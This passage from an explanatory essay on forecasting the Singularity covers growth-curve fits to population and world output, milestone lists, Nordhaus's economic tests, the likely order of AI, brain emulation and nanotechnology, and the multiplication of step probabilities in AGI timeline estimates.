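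The reply seems right for software research. A company can give all its engineers a new tool overnight, so the history of electric motors is a poor guide to how quickly they will adopt AI. But the company still needs chips, electricity and time for experiments, which it must fund with revenue or investors' money. If customers adopt AI slowly, revenue will grow slowly, and investors may stop funding the research before it becomes profitable. Slow adoption by customers could therefore delay an intelligence explosion even if the company's own researchers adopt AI at once.

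The two sides may also be forecasting different things. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense could begin in a few data centres while most hospitals still use their old software. Kurzweil's Singularity, which transforms human life, would require far more people to adopt the resulting technology. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technological change works. That fits much of this debate, although evidence could settle whether AI is speeding up research inside AI companies.

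### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance that it will come true. Moore's law helped to fulfil itself. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps of the improvements they would need to stay on the trend. Suppliers had a strong reason to invest if they believed the rest of the industry would keep up, and any company that doubted it risked falling behind.

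Governments respond to other forecasts with rules that make them less likely to come true. After Dolly the sheep was announced in 1997, many people predicted that someone would soon clone a human. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within weeks, and many countries later made it illegal. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Cloning also has a high failure rate in animals, but scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018, so technical difficulty is probably not the only reason.

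A forecast that influences its own outcome can still be accurate. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the public's reaction. Suppose optimism attracts money, so that a technology's chance of arriving by 2035 is 20% plus 0.6 times the published probability. Publishing 20% makes the real chance 32%, and publishing 80% makes it 68%. The only accurate forecast is 50%, because publishing it makes the real chance 50%.

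Now suppose that optimism leads to tighter regulation, and the chance is 80% minus 0.6 times the published probability. Publishing a forecast of 80% then lowers the chance to 32%, while a forecast of 50% is again accurate.

Forecasts could affect when a technology arrives, because investors might fund one that everyone expects and abandon one that nobody does. If this feedback is strong enough, several different forecasts could each be accurate. Nobody knows exactly how forecasts affect the arrival of a technology like AGI. AI companies' spending plans depend partly on forecasts of future demand, so if investors stop believing those forecasts, AGI could arrive later without any technical setback.

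### Which drivers can forecasters model?

Prices and spending are the easiest to include in a forecast, because companies report them every few months. A forecaster can use Wright's law to estimate how extra production would lower costs, and a range of elasticities to estimate how much customers would then spend. Companies' investment plans are useful for about a year ahead. Rules that already have a start date can be included directly, though governments may change them or grant exceptions.

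A forecaster can allow for a possible future rule in the same way as for an unlisted invention. In the earlier example of two normally distributed dates, technology A's median was five years before technology B's, and A had a 69% chance of coming first. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a rule that would delay A by ten years. A's chance of coming first is 31% with the rule, so its overall chance is

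(0.7 × 69%) + (0.3 × 31%) = 58%

The arithmetic is simple, but the 30% is usually a guess, so forecasters tend to hold public opinion, investors' patience and relations between governments constant. They often do the same with funding for less popular fields, such as molecular nanotechnology, and with slower changes, such as falling birth rates, which may reduce the number of future researchers.

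Trend forecasts indirectly include some effects of money, demand and politics. Farmer and Lafond's cost records cover wars, recessions and changes of government, so the error ranges of their forecasts reflect how much such events disrupted past progress. Those ranges work best for a technology whose funding and politics resemble those of the technologies in the records. Few of the recorded technologies depended on hundreds of billions of dollars of new investment each year, as AI now does.

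## Can a growth curve give the Singularity a date?

A growth curve can give the Singularity a date, but only if whatever drove past growth keeps working. Several researchers have fitted curves to long records of population, economic output or historical milestones, and found that the curves reach infinity in the first half of the twenty-first century. One curve gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026.

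### How growth can reach infinity

Exponential growth never reaches infinity. Something that doubles every 40 years will eventually be enormous, but it will still be finite on any given date.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size. Suppose the growth rate doubles each time the size doubles. If the first doubling takes 40 years, the next takes 20, then 10, then 5. At that pace, infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years.

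The general equation is

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Here y is the size, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size affects the growth rate. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s × y^B. If B is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is positive, integrating from a starting size y₀ gives

y₀^(−B) − y^(−B) = s × B × t

As y grows, y^(−B) shrinks towards zero, so the left side approaches y₀^(−B) but never exceeds it. The time t therefore has an upper limit, which is the date of infinity:

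T = y₀^(−B) / (s × B) = 1 / (B × starting growth rate)

If growth starts at 2% a year, size becomes infinite in 50 years if B is 1 and in 100 years if B is 0.5. Even a B of 0.01 gives a date, though it is 5,000 years away.

Economists usually avoid equations like this. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes two who rejected every equation for the growth of knowledge that reached infinity in finite time, which left them with exponential growth. Sandberg replies that an equation can describe growth well for a long time, even if something it leaves out will stop the growth before it reaches infinity.

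### Friday 13 November 2026

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) modeled world population growth as hyperbolic. Population models usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. *Doomsday* suggested that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment and grow faster.

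They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from one another. They then found the curve with the smallest squared errors:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of about 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. On this curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before it reaches infinity. The typical error was about 7%, and the date had a margin of 5.5 years either way.

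Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same formula and the evidence of his day to predict the date to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have predicted it to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. The formula also puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of the actual population.

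| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2.7 billion | 2.9 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

For more than thirty years after the forecast, the population was slightly above the curve. But *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, reports that the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Under the formula, the rate should have kept rising, to about 14% a year by 2020. Someone who checked only the totals would have seen no problem until the 1990s, two decades after growth began to slow.

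The margin of error extends to 2032, but it covers only uncertainty about the numbers in the formula, not the chance that population would stop following the formula.

Von Foerster and his colleagues said the population would become infinite if growth continued as it had for two thousand years, but they didn't expect that to happen. They wanted governments to prevent it by cutting the average family to just over two children. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that the worldwide average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

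### The loop that broke

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the curve in 1993. In his model, which Sandberg summarises, more people have more ideas, and better technology lets the land feed more people. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so each inventor can help the whole population. Kremer assumed that technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, and that people stay at subsistence level because any extra output supports a larger population. These assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is a B of 1.

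The loop broke when people stopped having more children as their incomes rose. It would have broken soon afterwards anyway, because by 2020 the formula required the population to double in about three and a half years, which is impossible even if every woman has as many children as she can.

Scott Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop in which people turned wealth into food, food into more people, and more people into more ideas. If companies could spend their money on AI systems that do research, wealth would produce researchers again, and hyperbolic growth could resume even if the AI were not much smarter than people. He expects something else to limit growth eventually, though perhaps only after some very strange changes.

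Davidson (2021) gives much the same explanation of the past in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Growth in world output sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years because labour, capital and technology could all build up as output rose. But income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years, partly because birth rates fell.

Even if Alexander is right, the population curve can't provide the new date, because two thousand years of population figures don't show when AI will be able to replace researchers or how much an extra AI researcher would discover.

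### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use the technology of one stage to create the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it.

As evidence, he plotted major events in the history of life and technology against the time until the next event. The gaps shrink from billions of years to a few years. One of his charts uses a list by Theodore Modis, a forecaster who draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it. The list runs from the early universe to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

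Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that Kurzweil had misidentified his own curve. Korotayev converted each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years became 0.01 milestones a year. Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, but a hyperbola fits the rates much better:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

This gives about one milestone per thousand years in AD 29 and one per century in 1829. The curve fits nearly perfectly, with an R² of 0.999 (1 would mean it accounts for all the variation). Korotayev then repeated the fit with a list of milestones that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently from entirely different sources. The result was almost the same curve, reaching infinity in 2027.

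People choose milestones with hindsight, which can produce a hyperbola by itself, so the agreement with von Foerster's 2026.87 is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose someone picks four events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago because recent events are easier to remember and seem more important. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is 90% of the time between the earlier event and the present, so the rate of events follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity on the day the person writes the list, whatever century that is.

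Anyone who lists milestones has to choose which events to group together. Modis counts the discovery of DNA's structure, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik as one milestone, and the first mammals, birds and dinosaurs as another. Splitting either group would create new gaps between milestones and change the curve.

Korotayev says he had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their milestones, and took the lists seriously only when they produced nearly identical equations. Because the lists were independent, the match can't be due to copying and is less likely to be due to one person's odd choices. It could still reflect a bias that both men shared, such as giving more weight to recent history. The date also depends on the method, since Panov's own calculation from his list put the Singularity in 2004.

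Korotayev thinks the date, around 2029, marks a turning point after which technological progress slows, as population growth did, rather than speeding up enormously. He also thinks the slowdown began decades ago. His curve fits the data almost perfectly, but his forecast is almost the opposite of Kurzweil's.

### Could the same history be an S-curve?

An S-curve looks almost exponential at first, then bends and levels off. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, fitted both an S-curve and an exponential to his milestones. He assumed all the milestones were equally important, so a shorter gap meant a larger increase in complexity per year. He measured progress along the curve by milestone number because the recent events were too close together in calendar time.

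Both curves fitted the data about equally well except at the latest point, where the exponential was too high. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve predicted the next two for 2033 and 2078. Modis thinks nothing since the 1990s has been as important as the internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and concludes that the S-curve is right.

Hindsight is a problem here as well. Korotayev's hyperbola implies milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Someone who wanted to confirm it could suggest the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, the Covid pandemic in 2020, and AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems in 2026. Modis could reject them all, and without a rule for what counts as a milestone, neither could be shown to be wrong.

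In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to data that require less judgement, the running total of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. Three overlapping S-curves, one for each wave of AI research, gave an R² of 0.9996, compared with 0.9452 for an exponential. They concluded that the current wave was growing fastest in about 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers made a fundamental breakthrough.

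Their results don't favour the S-curves as clearly as this suggests. Three S-curves have ten adjustable numbers, so they can follow the data closely. Jin and colleagues used a score that penalises extra numbers, and the S-curves still easily beat the exponential, with 168.55 against 443.68 (lower is better). But a curve that researchers use to model financial bubbles, which accelerates towards a critical date, scored 168.88, practically a tie. The data therefore fit growth that gradually slows about as well as growth that accelerates until a sudden break.

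Data that end before an S-curve bends are also little help in predicting where it will bend. Jin and colleagues' data stop in 2023, and they put the midpoint of their curve in 2024. Modis's S-curve has its midpoint at his last milestone. Both estimates might be right, but it would be quite a coincidence for the rate of progress to peak just as the data ran out.

The forecast looks doubtful so far. Jin and colleagues also fitted an S-curve to AI papers on the preprint server arXiv. The curve levels off at about 389,000 papers in total, with the yearly number peaking at roughly 31,000 around the end of 2024 and then falling. But submissions in all subjects roughly doubled between September 2024 and September 2026, to 40,363 a month, according to arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). If AI papers had declined, other subjects would have to account for the whole increase,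 which is very unlikely.

More papers don't necessarily mean more progress, since AI has made papers easier to write and moderators have complained about papers with little substance. AI's abilities are better evidence. FrontierMath scores jumped during 2026, which hardly suggests that AI progress had peaked two years earlier. The wave could still fade by 2040, as predicted.

### Twelve thousand years of world output

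Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His figures run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each in 1990 prices, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The early figures are rough, but adjusting them for likely errors moved his date by only three or four years.

He illustrates the mechanism with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Investing that output doubles each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investing those 4 units triples each input, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the next round each input rises sevenfold and output rises 49-fold. If technology stayed the same, growth would not accelerate.

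Real history has wars, plagues and lucky inventions, so Roodman added random shocks and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Output became infinite before 3000 BC in some of them and still hadn't by AD 5000 in others. When he started the simulations from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10^69. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

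These odds apply only if the model is correct, and the date depends on which data Roodman used:

| Data | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BC (his preferred version) | 2047 |
| The same, but stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| World output over a million years, with figures for every year since 1950 | 2060 |
| World output over a million years, with one figure per decade since 1950 | 2041 |
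| World population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

Adding the data from 2000 to 2019 delayed by 16 years the date when the curve reaches infinity, so after 19 years that date was only three years closer.

Recent growth has been slower than the curve requires. With Roodman's preferred B of 0.55, the simple formula without random shocks requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 for output to become infinite in 2047. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, the same formula gives about 2069.

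The model also missed the Industrial Revolution. When Roodman used only the data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Growth was then faster than the model predicted until 1913, and it has been slower since 1990. Output has roughly followed one curve over the long run, but it has departed from that curve for a century at a time, so a forecast for the next thirty years could easily be wrong.

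Other growth curves give different dates. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, modelled the supply of and demand for investment, and expected a switch to very fast growth around 2150. He later described economic history as a series of exponential phases, each faster than the last, and suggested that in the next phase the economy might double within days. Such growth would transform the world but never become infinite.

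Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread and the sun supplies only so much energy. When he added to his model natural resources that growth uses up, output shot up and then collapsed to almost nothing. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another growth explosion. A commenter on a reposted copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argued that models of early growth naturally stop working and that there is little reason to ponder why this one did.

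### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a Singularity in recent American data instead of extending a curve. The cost of computing had fallen by about 53% a year since 1940, but he pointed out that this alone needn't speed up the economy, because people can't eat information, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials.

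As with Quiggin's knife-edge, growth depends on how readily people switch to information as it gets cheaper. If they don't, they spend a growing share of their money on things that improve slowly, such as handicrafts, which holds growth down. Nordhaus also applied the idea to production, where companies might replace workers with computers and software.

He then listed what the data should show if a Singularity were approaching. The table lists five of his tests, based partly on the descriptions in Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*.

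| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Investment goods get cheaper relative to wages at an accelerating rate | No |
| The capital stock rises rapidly relative to output | No |
| Owners of capital receive a growing share of national income | Yes, but the rise was modest |
| Software and other information assets make up a growing share of capital | Yes, but they were still only 6–7% |

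Futurism counts two of Nordhaus's seven indicators as met. Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near, and the slow movement of the two positive indicators suggested that it was many decades away.

The tests are useful because each one checks part of a mechanism, and forecasters can repeat them as new data arrive. Nordhaus wanted such a "running scoreboard". But the tests could give little warning, because information assets might grow rapidly for years while still a small part of the economy, and productivity figures would barely change until late in the process. His data also predate the current spending on data centres, so an extrapolation from the slow trends of 2015 is probably out of date.

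*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows how a Singularity could happen even if companies gain less and less from each extra piece of data. In its model, data never wear out, which, combined with investment in machines, is enough to make output infinite in finite time. Nordhaus had assumed instead that the productivity of capital would keep growing exponentially for reasons outside his model. Dating the Singularity with either model requires good estimates of how easily machines replace people.

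### What a good fit can show

A close fit to a long record is evidence about the past. Hyperbolic growth can explain why population took many centuries to double in ancient times but less than forty years after 1950, while exponential growth can't. Kremer's loop provides a plausible reason for hyperbolic growth. The evidence for acceleration in population and output is much stronger than the evidence from milestone lists, because those lists depend on someone's judgment of which events are important.

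The fit doesn't show whether the loop still works, but forecasters can check whether growth is still speeding up as size increases. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes such a test for AI. The test uses a number p, the percentage by which the yearly increase rises when the total rises by 1%. If p is 1, growth is exponential. A Singularity requires p to stay above 1, with no physical limits, such as a shortage of power or memory, holding growth back.

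This test would have exposed the problem with von Foerster's forecast early. In 1968 the world had about 3.5 billion people and was adding roughly 75 million a year. By 1988 it had 5.1 billion and was adding about 90 million a year, which gives a p of about 0.5. The population was still above von Foerster's curve, but unless its growth sped up again, it would not reach infinity on any date.

A hyperbola does give a date by which it must stop fitting the data, because it becomes infinite on that date and nothing real can. Population had to depart from von Foerster's curve before November 2026, and world output will have to depart from Roodman's before the date when that curve becomes infinite. Population growth slowed decades before the deadline. Output growth might also slow early, or output might collapse, or grow enormously before it levels off. The same fit to past data is compatible with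 all of these outcomes.

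## Does the Singularity depend on which technology comes first?

The order affects when the Singularity might happen and what it would be like, but perhaps not whether it happens. People have proposed several routes to greater-than-human intelligence, and if any one of them is enough, the failure of the others wouldn't prevent the Singularity. By December 2026, AI was far ahead of both nanotechnology and brain emulation, though some writers had expected one or the other to arrive before human-level AI.

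### The orders people expected

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil describes three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. By robotics he mostly means strong AI, which is AI at or above the human level. Genetics was already advancing fast when the book came out. He expected molecular nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s and human-level AI to follow by 2029. He also thought nanotechnology would help produce the AI, because tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels could record how the brain works and engineers could copy its methods.

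In about 2009, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall guessed that real AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade beyond that. He made the guess in *Nanotech and AI*, written for the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology.

The economist Robin Hanson described a third possibility in *The Age of Em* (2016), in which whole brain emulation comes first. In his scenario, companies copy the emulations of their best workers, and these copies soon do almost all the work. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their fields had moved towards human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5% to 10%, and at that rate human-level AI would be two to four centuries away.

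Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that Hanson's world requires emulations to have a large head start over other routes to AGI. Emulations would have to become cheaper than human workers, and the economy would then have to settle around them. Other attempts to build AGI would have to remain unsuccessful throughout that time, even with fast-thinking emulations working on them.

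In January 1999, Bryan Moss asked members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, to describe how the next few major technologies would turn out, with "no dates or predictions". In *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999), then aged 19, put collaborative filtering (software that recommends things by comparing people's tastes) first. He expected neurohacking, or altering the brain to increase mental energy and intelligence, to arrive at around the same time and cause religious riots. He called nanotechnology a "wild card" that might arrive at any time and would probably destroy the world. He thought the best hope was for someone to build a self-improving AI first. Despite Moss's request, he wrote that it should all be over by 2025, or between 2005 and 2040 at the extremes.

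Collaborative filtering did spread first, through online shops and film services, but neurohacking never followed. Nanotechnology can't count for or against Yudkowsky's order, because the order allows it to arrive at any time.

Kurzweil was right to put genetics first, at least judging by practical use. Millions of people received mRNA vaccines starting in 2020, and regulators first approved a CRISPR gene-editing treatment in 2023. But AI then came into wide use while molecular nanotechnology had no practical use. Nobody has built a human brain emulation or a nanofactory, and people still disagree about AGI, so the order of the final milestones isn't settled. Hall's order still looks very likely to be right, although his guess of roughly 2019 for AI was too early.

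### Brain emulation lacks data

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out. An emulation of the writer would have the memory or report that it didn't.

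Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Mapping the worm *C. elegans* cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Even at that price, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $200–300 million, and that paying people to correct the software's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion.

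Researchers have finished a verified map of a male fruit fly's brain, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The map's release led to many videos in which virtual flies seemed to play the computer games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that nobody has uploaded a fly. The Beat Saber program could play only the one track it had learned, and it made little use of what the fly saw. The map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each neuron. One well-known model gives every neuron the same properties.

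Supporters of the company Eon Systems make a larger claim for its virtual fly, which uses a brain model to control a simulated body. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reports that an earlier version without a body predicted movements with 95% accuracy. That is impressive for a simulation, but accurate predictions alone can't show that the model works the same way as a fly's brain.

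Brain emulation mainly lacks experimental data, not computing power. Supercomputers can already run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once in enough detail to separate individual signals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) reports that the capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, doubling only about every four years. Sandberg and Bostrom's hardware dates are therefore a poor guide to when emulation will arrive, as they had warned. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

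### Eighteen carbon atoms

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised molecular nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* but gave no date for its arrival. When he and two co-authors later asked when it would arrive, they answered, "No one knows" (Ventura, 2026, *Engines of Creation at 40*).

In May 2026, engineers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported that they had placed 18 carbon atoms on silicon in the shape of an X. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe the method:

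1. They cool the equipment to 4 degrees above absolute zero and knock two hydrogen atoms off a silicon chip, leaving a reactive spot.
2. Below the chip stands a tool molecule holding a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. They remove the iodine.
3. They line up the molecule with the spot and bring the two together in steps less than half the length of the carbon pair, until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
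4. They pull the chip and the molecule apart. The tool's own bond to the carbon breaks, and the pair stays on the chip.

The X took nine such transfers, each with a fresh molecule. In a separate test, the engineers built two four-atom carbon chains side by side. The four steps worked 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. If they were independent, the whole sequence would succeed about 70% of the time. For an even chance of completing a thousand steps without an error, each step would have to work 99.93% of the time.

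Better tools can help. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), related work by the same company, describes a tool that sometimes added carbon and sometimes removed a silicon atom instead. The researchers replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. AI may also speed up this kind of work. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have built an AI system that positions individual molecules, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026).

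Hall blamed the slow progress on funding, which attracted researchers to near-term applications that did little for the original goal. But he thought the same had happened in AI, so this alone can't explain why AI pulled ahead. A more likely reason is that AI companies can sell each improved model and spend the revenue on the next, whereas a partly finished nanofactory has no customers. Nanotechnology researchers also get feedback slowly, because they have to make and inspect each structure at very low temperatures.

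Scientific doubts probably discouraged funders as well. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one by one. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that enzymes already guide molecules into position. The Canadian experiments partly answer Smalley's objection because the tool releases its carbon, though only in one kind of reaction on a carefully prepared surface.

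### How good are Kurzweil's dates?

Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and rated 86% of them correct or essentially correct.

Other people have given Kurzweil much lower scores. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford University, divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. Their verdicts split about evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, who judged more than half of the statements plainly false. Dan Luu gave Kurzweil a score of 7%.

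The scores differ partly because each judge chose which statements to count and how strictly to read them. Armstrong's two exercises are the easiest to compare, and they suggest that Kurzweil's forecasts were less accurate over longer periods. For example, he expected manufacturers to begin using nanoengineered machines by 2019.

These scores are a good reason to doubt a Kurzweil date that has no other support, but they are less useful for judging his most famous forecast, human-level AI by 2029. When he made it, most AI researchers expected human-level AI much later, and AI has since advanced faster than most of them predicted. He could be nearly right about that date even though he wrongly expected nanotechnology to come first.

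### Why the order might still matter

Suppose every route eventually leads to machines far more intelligent than people. The order would still affect the years in between.

If brain emulations came first, they would begin as human minds. Hanson thinks they might typically run about a thousand times faster than people, yet he uses ordinary economics and psychology to predict how they would live. An emulation society could therefore change too fast for anyone else to follow, as in Kurzweil's Singularity, without immediately creating Vinge's prediction horizon. Vinge doubted that speed alone would produce greater insight, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. If AGI designed from scratch came first, people would have less reason to expect it to have human motives or habits, so the horizon might come sooner.

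Someone who funds emulation because they think it is the safest route could cause brain-inspired AI to arrive first. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explains how this could happen through technology coupling. Neuroscientists working towards emulation would discover how parts of the brain operate, and engineers could use a few of those principles to build brain-inspired AI before anyone had the detail needed to copy a whole brain. Bostrom thinks brain-inspired AI would be the most dangerous kind, because it would be messier than AI designed from scratch and would lack the human values that an emulation inherits.

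Eth compares what each route requires:

| Route | What engineers do | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| AGI from scratch | Devise their own algorithms | Computing hardware and AI research |
| Brain-inspired AGI | Borrow general principles from the brain | Computing hardware and neuroscience |
| Whole brain emulation | Copy a particular brain | Computing hardware, detailed neuroscience and tiny probes that record inside living brains |

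Eth thinks the probes could help emulation more than brain-inspired AI. Emulation would probably be impossible without them, because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and at the connections between them. (Sandberg and Bostrom disagreed because they thought scanning dead tissue and experimenting on neurons might provide enough detail.) Brain-inspired AI needs only general principles of how the brain works.

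For example, suppose brain-inspired AI is due in 2050, emulation in 2052 and AGI from scratch in 2065. If better probes bring emulation forward by six years and brain-inspired AI by three, emulation arrives first, in 2046, a year before brain-inspired AI. But if AGI from scratch is due in 2035, it arrives first with or without the probes.

Bostrom and Eth also disagree about whether emulation would be a good first step. Bostrom argues that people would still face a dangerous transition to AGI built from scratch afterwards, so developing emulation first adds a risk. Eth replies that emulations of intelligent and ethical people could make the later transition safer, but he concedes that a competitive market might favor profitable emulations over ethical ones.

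Events since 2017 have made this less urgent. Today's leading AI systems belong to Eth's from-scratch route, which is so far ahead that better probes are unlikely to change which route succeeds first. The clearest coupling so far is that AI helps emulation research, since AI software now traces neurons through brain images. These developments are a poor test of Bostrom's argument because few people have tried to build emulations, but they suggest that emulation is more likely to come after AGI than before it.

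### Any route or every step

Suppose three routes to greater-than-human intelligence have chances of 30%, 20% and 10% of succeeding by a certain date. If any one route is enough and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.496

or about 50%. Now suppose the same percentages belong to three steps, all of them necessary. The chance of completing all three is

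0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006

or 0.6%. The answer is about eighty times lower, although none of the individual probabilities has changed.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses the second kind of calculation. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less, and lists ten steps that would all have to succeed by 2043. Each percentage in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

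| Step | Their estimate | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | Much closer, with AI solving famous mathematical problems |
| AGI learns faster than people | 40% | Unclear for skills that need real-world practice |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker | 16% | Already true of some desk work |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | Not yet |
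| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | Spending is growing fast, but voters oppose many data centres |
| Regulation doesn't cause too much delay | 70% | Unsettled until 2043 |
| AI itself doesn't cause too much delay | 90% | Unsettled until 2043 |
| Wars don't cause too much delay | 70% | Unsettled until 2043 |
| Pandemics don't cause too much delay | 90% | Unsettled until 2043 |
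| Severe depressions don't cause too much delay | 95% | Unsettled until 2043 |

Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%. The 16% for running costs lowers the result most, and it now looks too low. It relied on an estimate that matching the brain would take about a million calculations each time a signal crossed a connection between neurons. In the discussion below the essay, Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the number of calculations. Cutting it by a factor of 10 to 100 would raise the 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points, but the result would still be below 1%.

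Another forecast based on the brain's computing power also predicted too late a date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with biology to estimate when people could afford to train AGI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2023 update moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and even 2043 now seems late. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the computing needed for language models had halved about every eight months.

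Even if the first three steps were certain, the probabilities of the other seven would multiply to only about 10%, so rapid progress in software alone wouldn't make the outcome likely. Critics also have to show that the remaining percentages are too low or that multiplying them is a mistake.

### Objections to the ten steps

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that success in one area can make up for failure in another. He compared the method to estimating a 1 in 32 chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average, because each quantity has a 1 in 2 chance of being above average. The correct answer is 1 in 2, since a high value can offset a low one. Similarly, better algorithms could reduce the number of chips required, and a sufficiently intelligent AI could get useful work out of crude robots.

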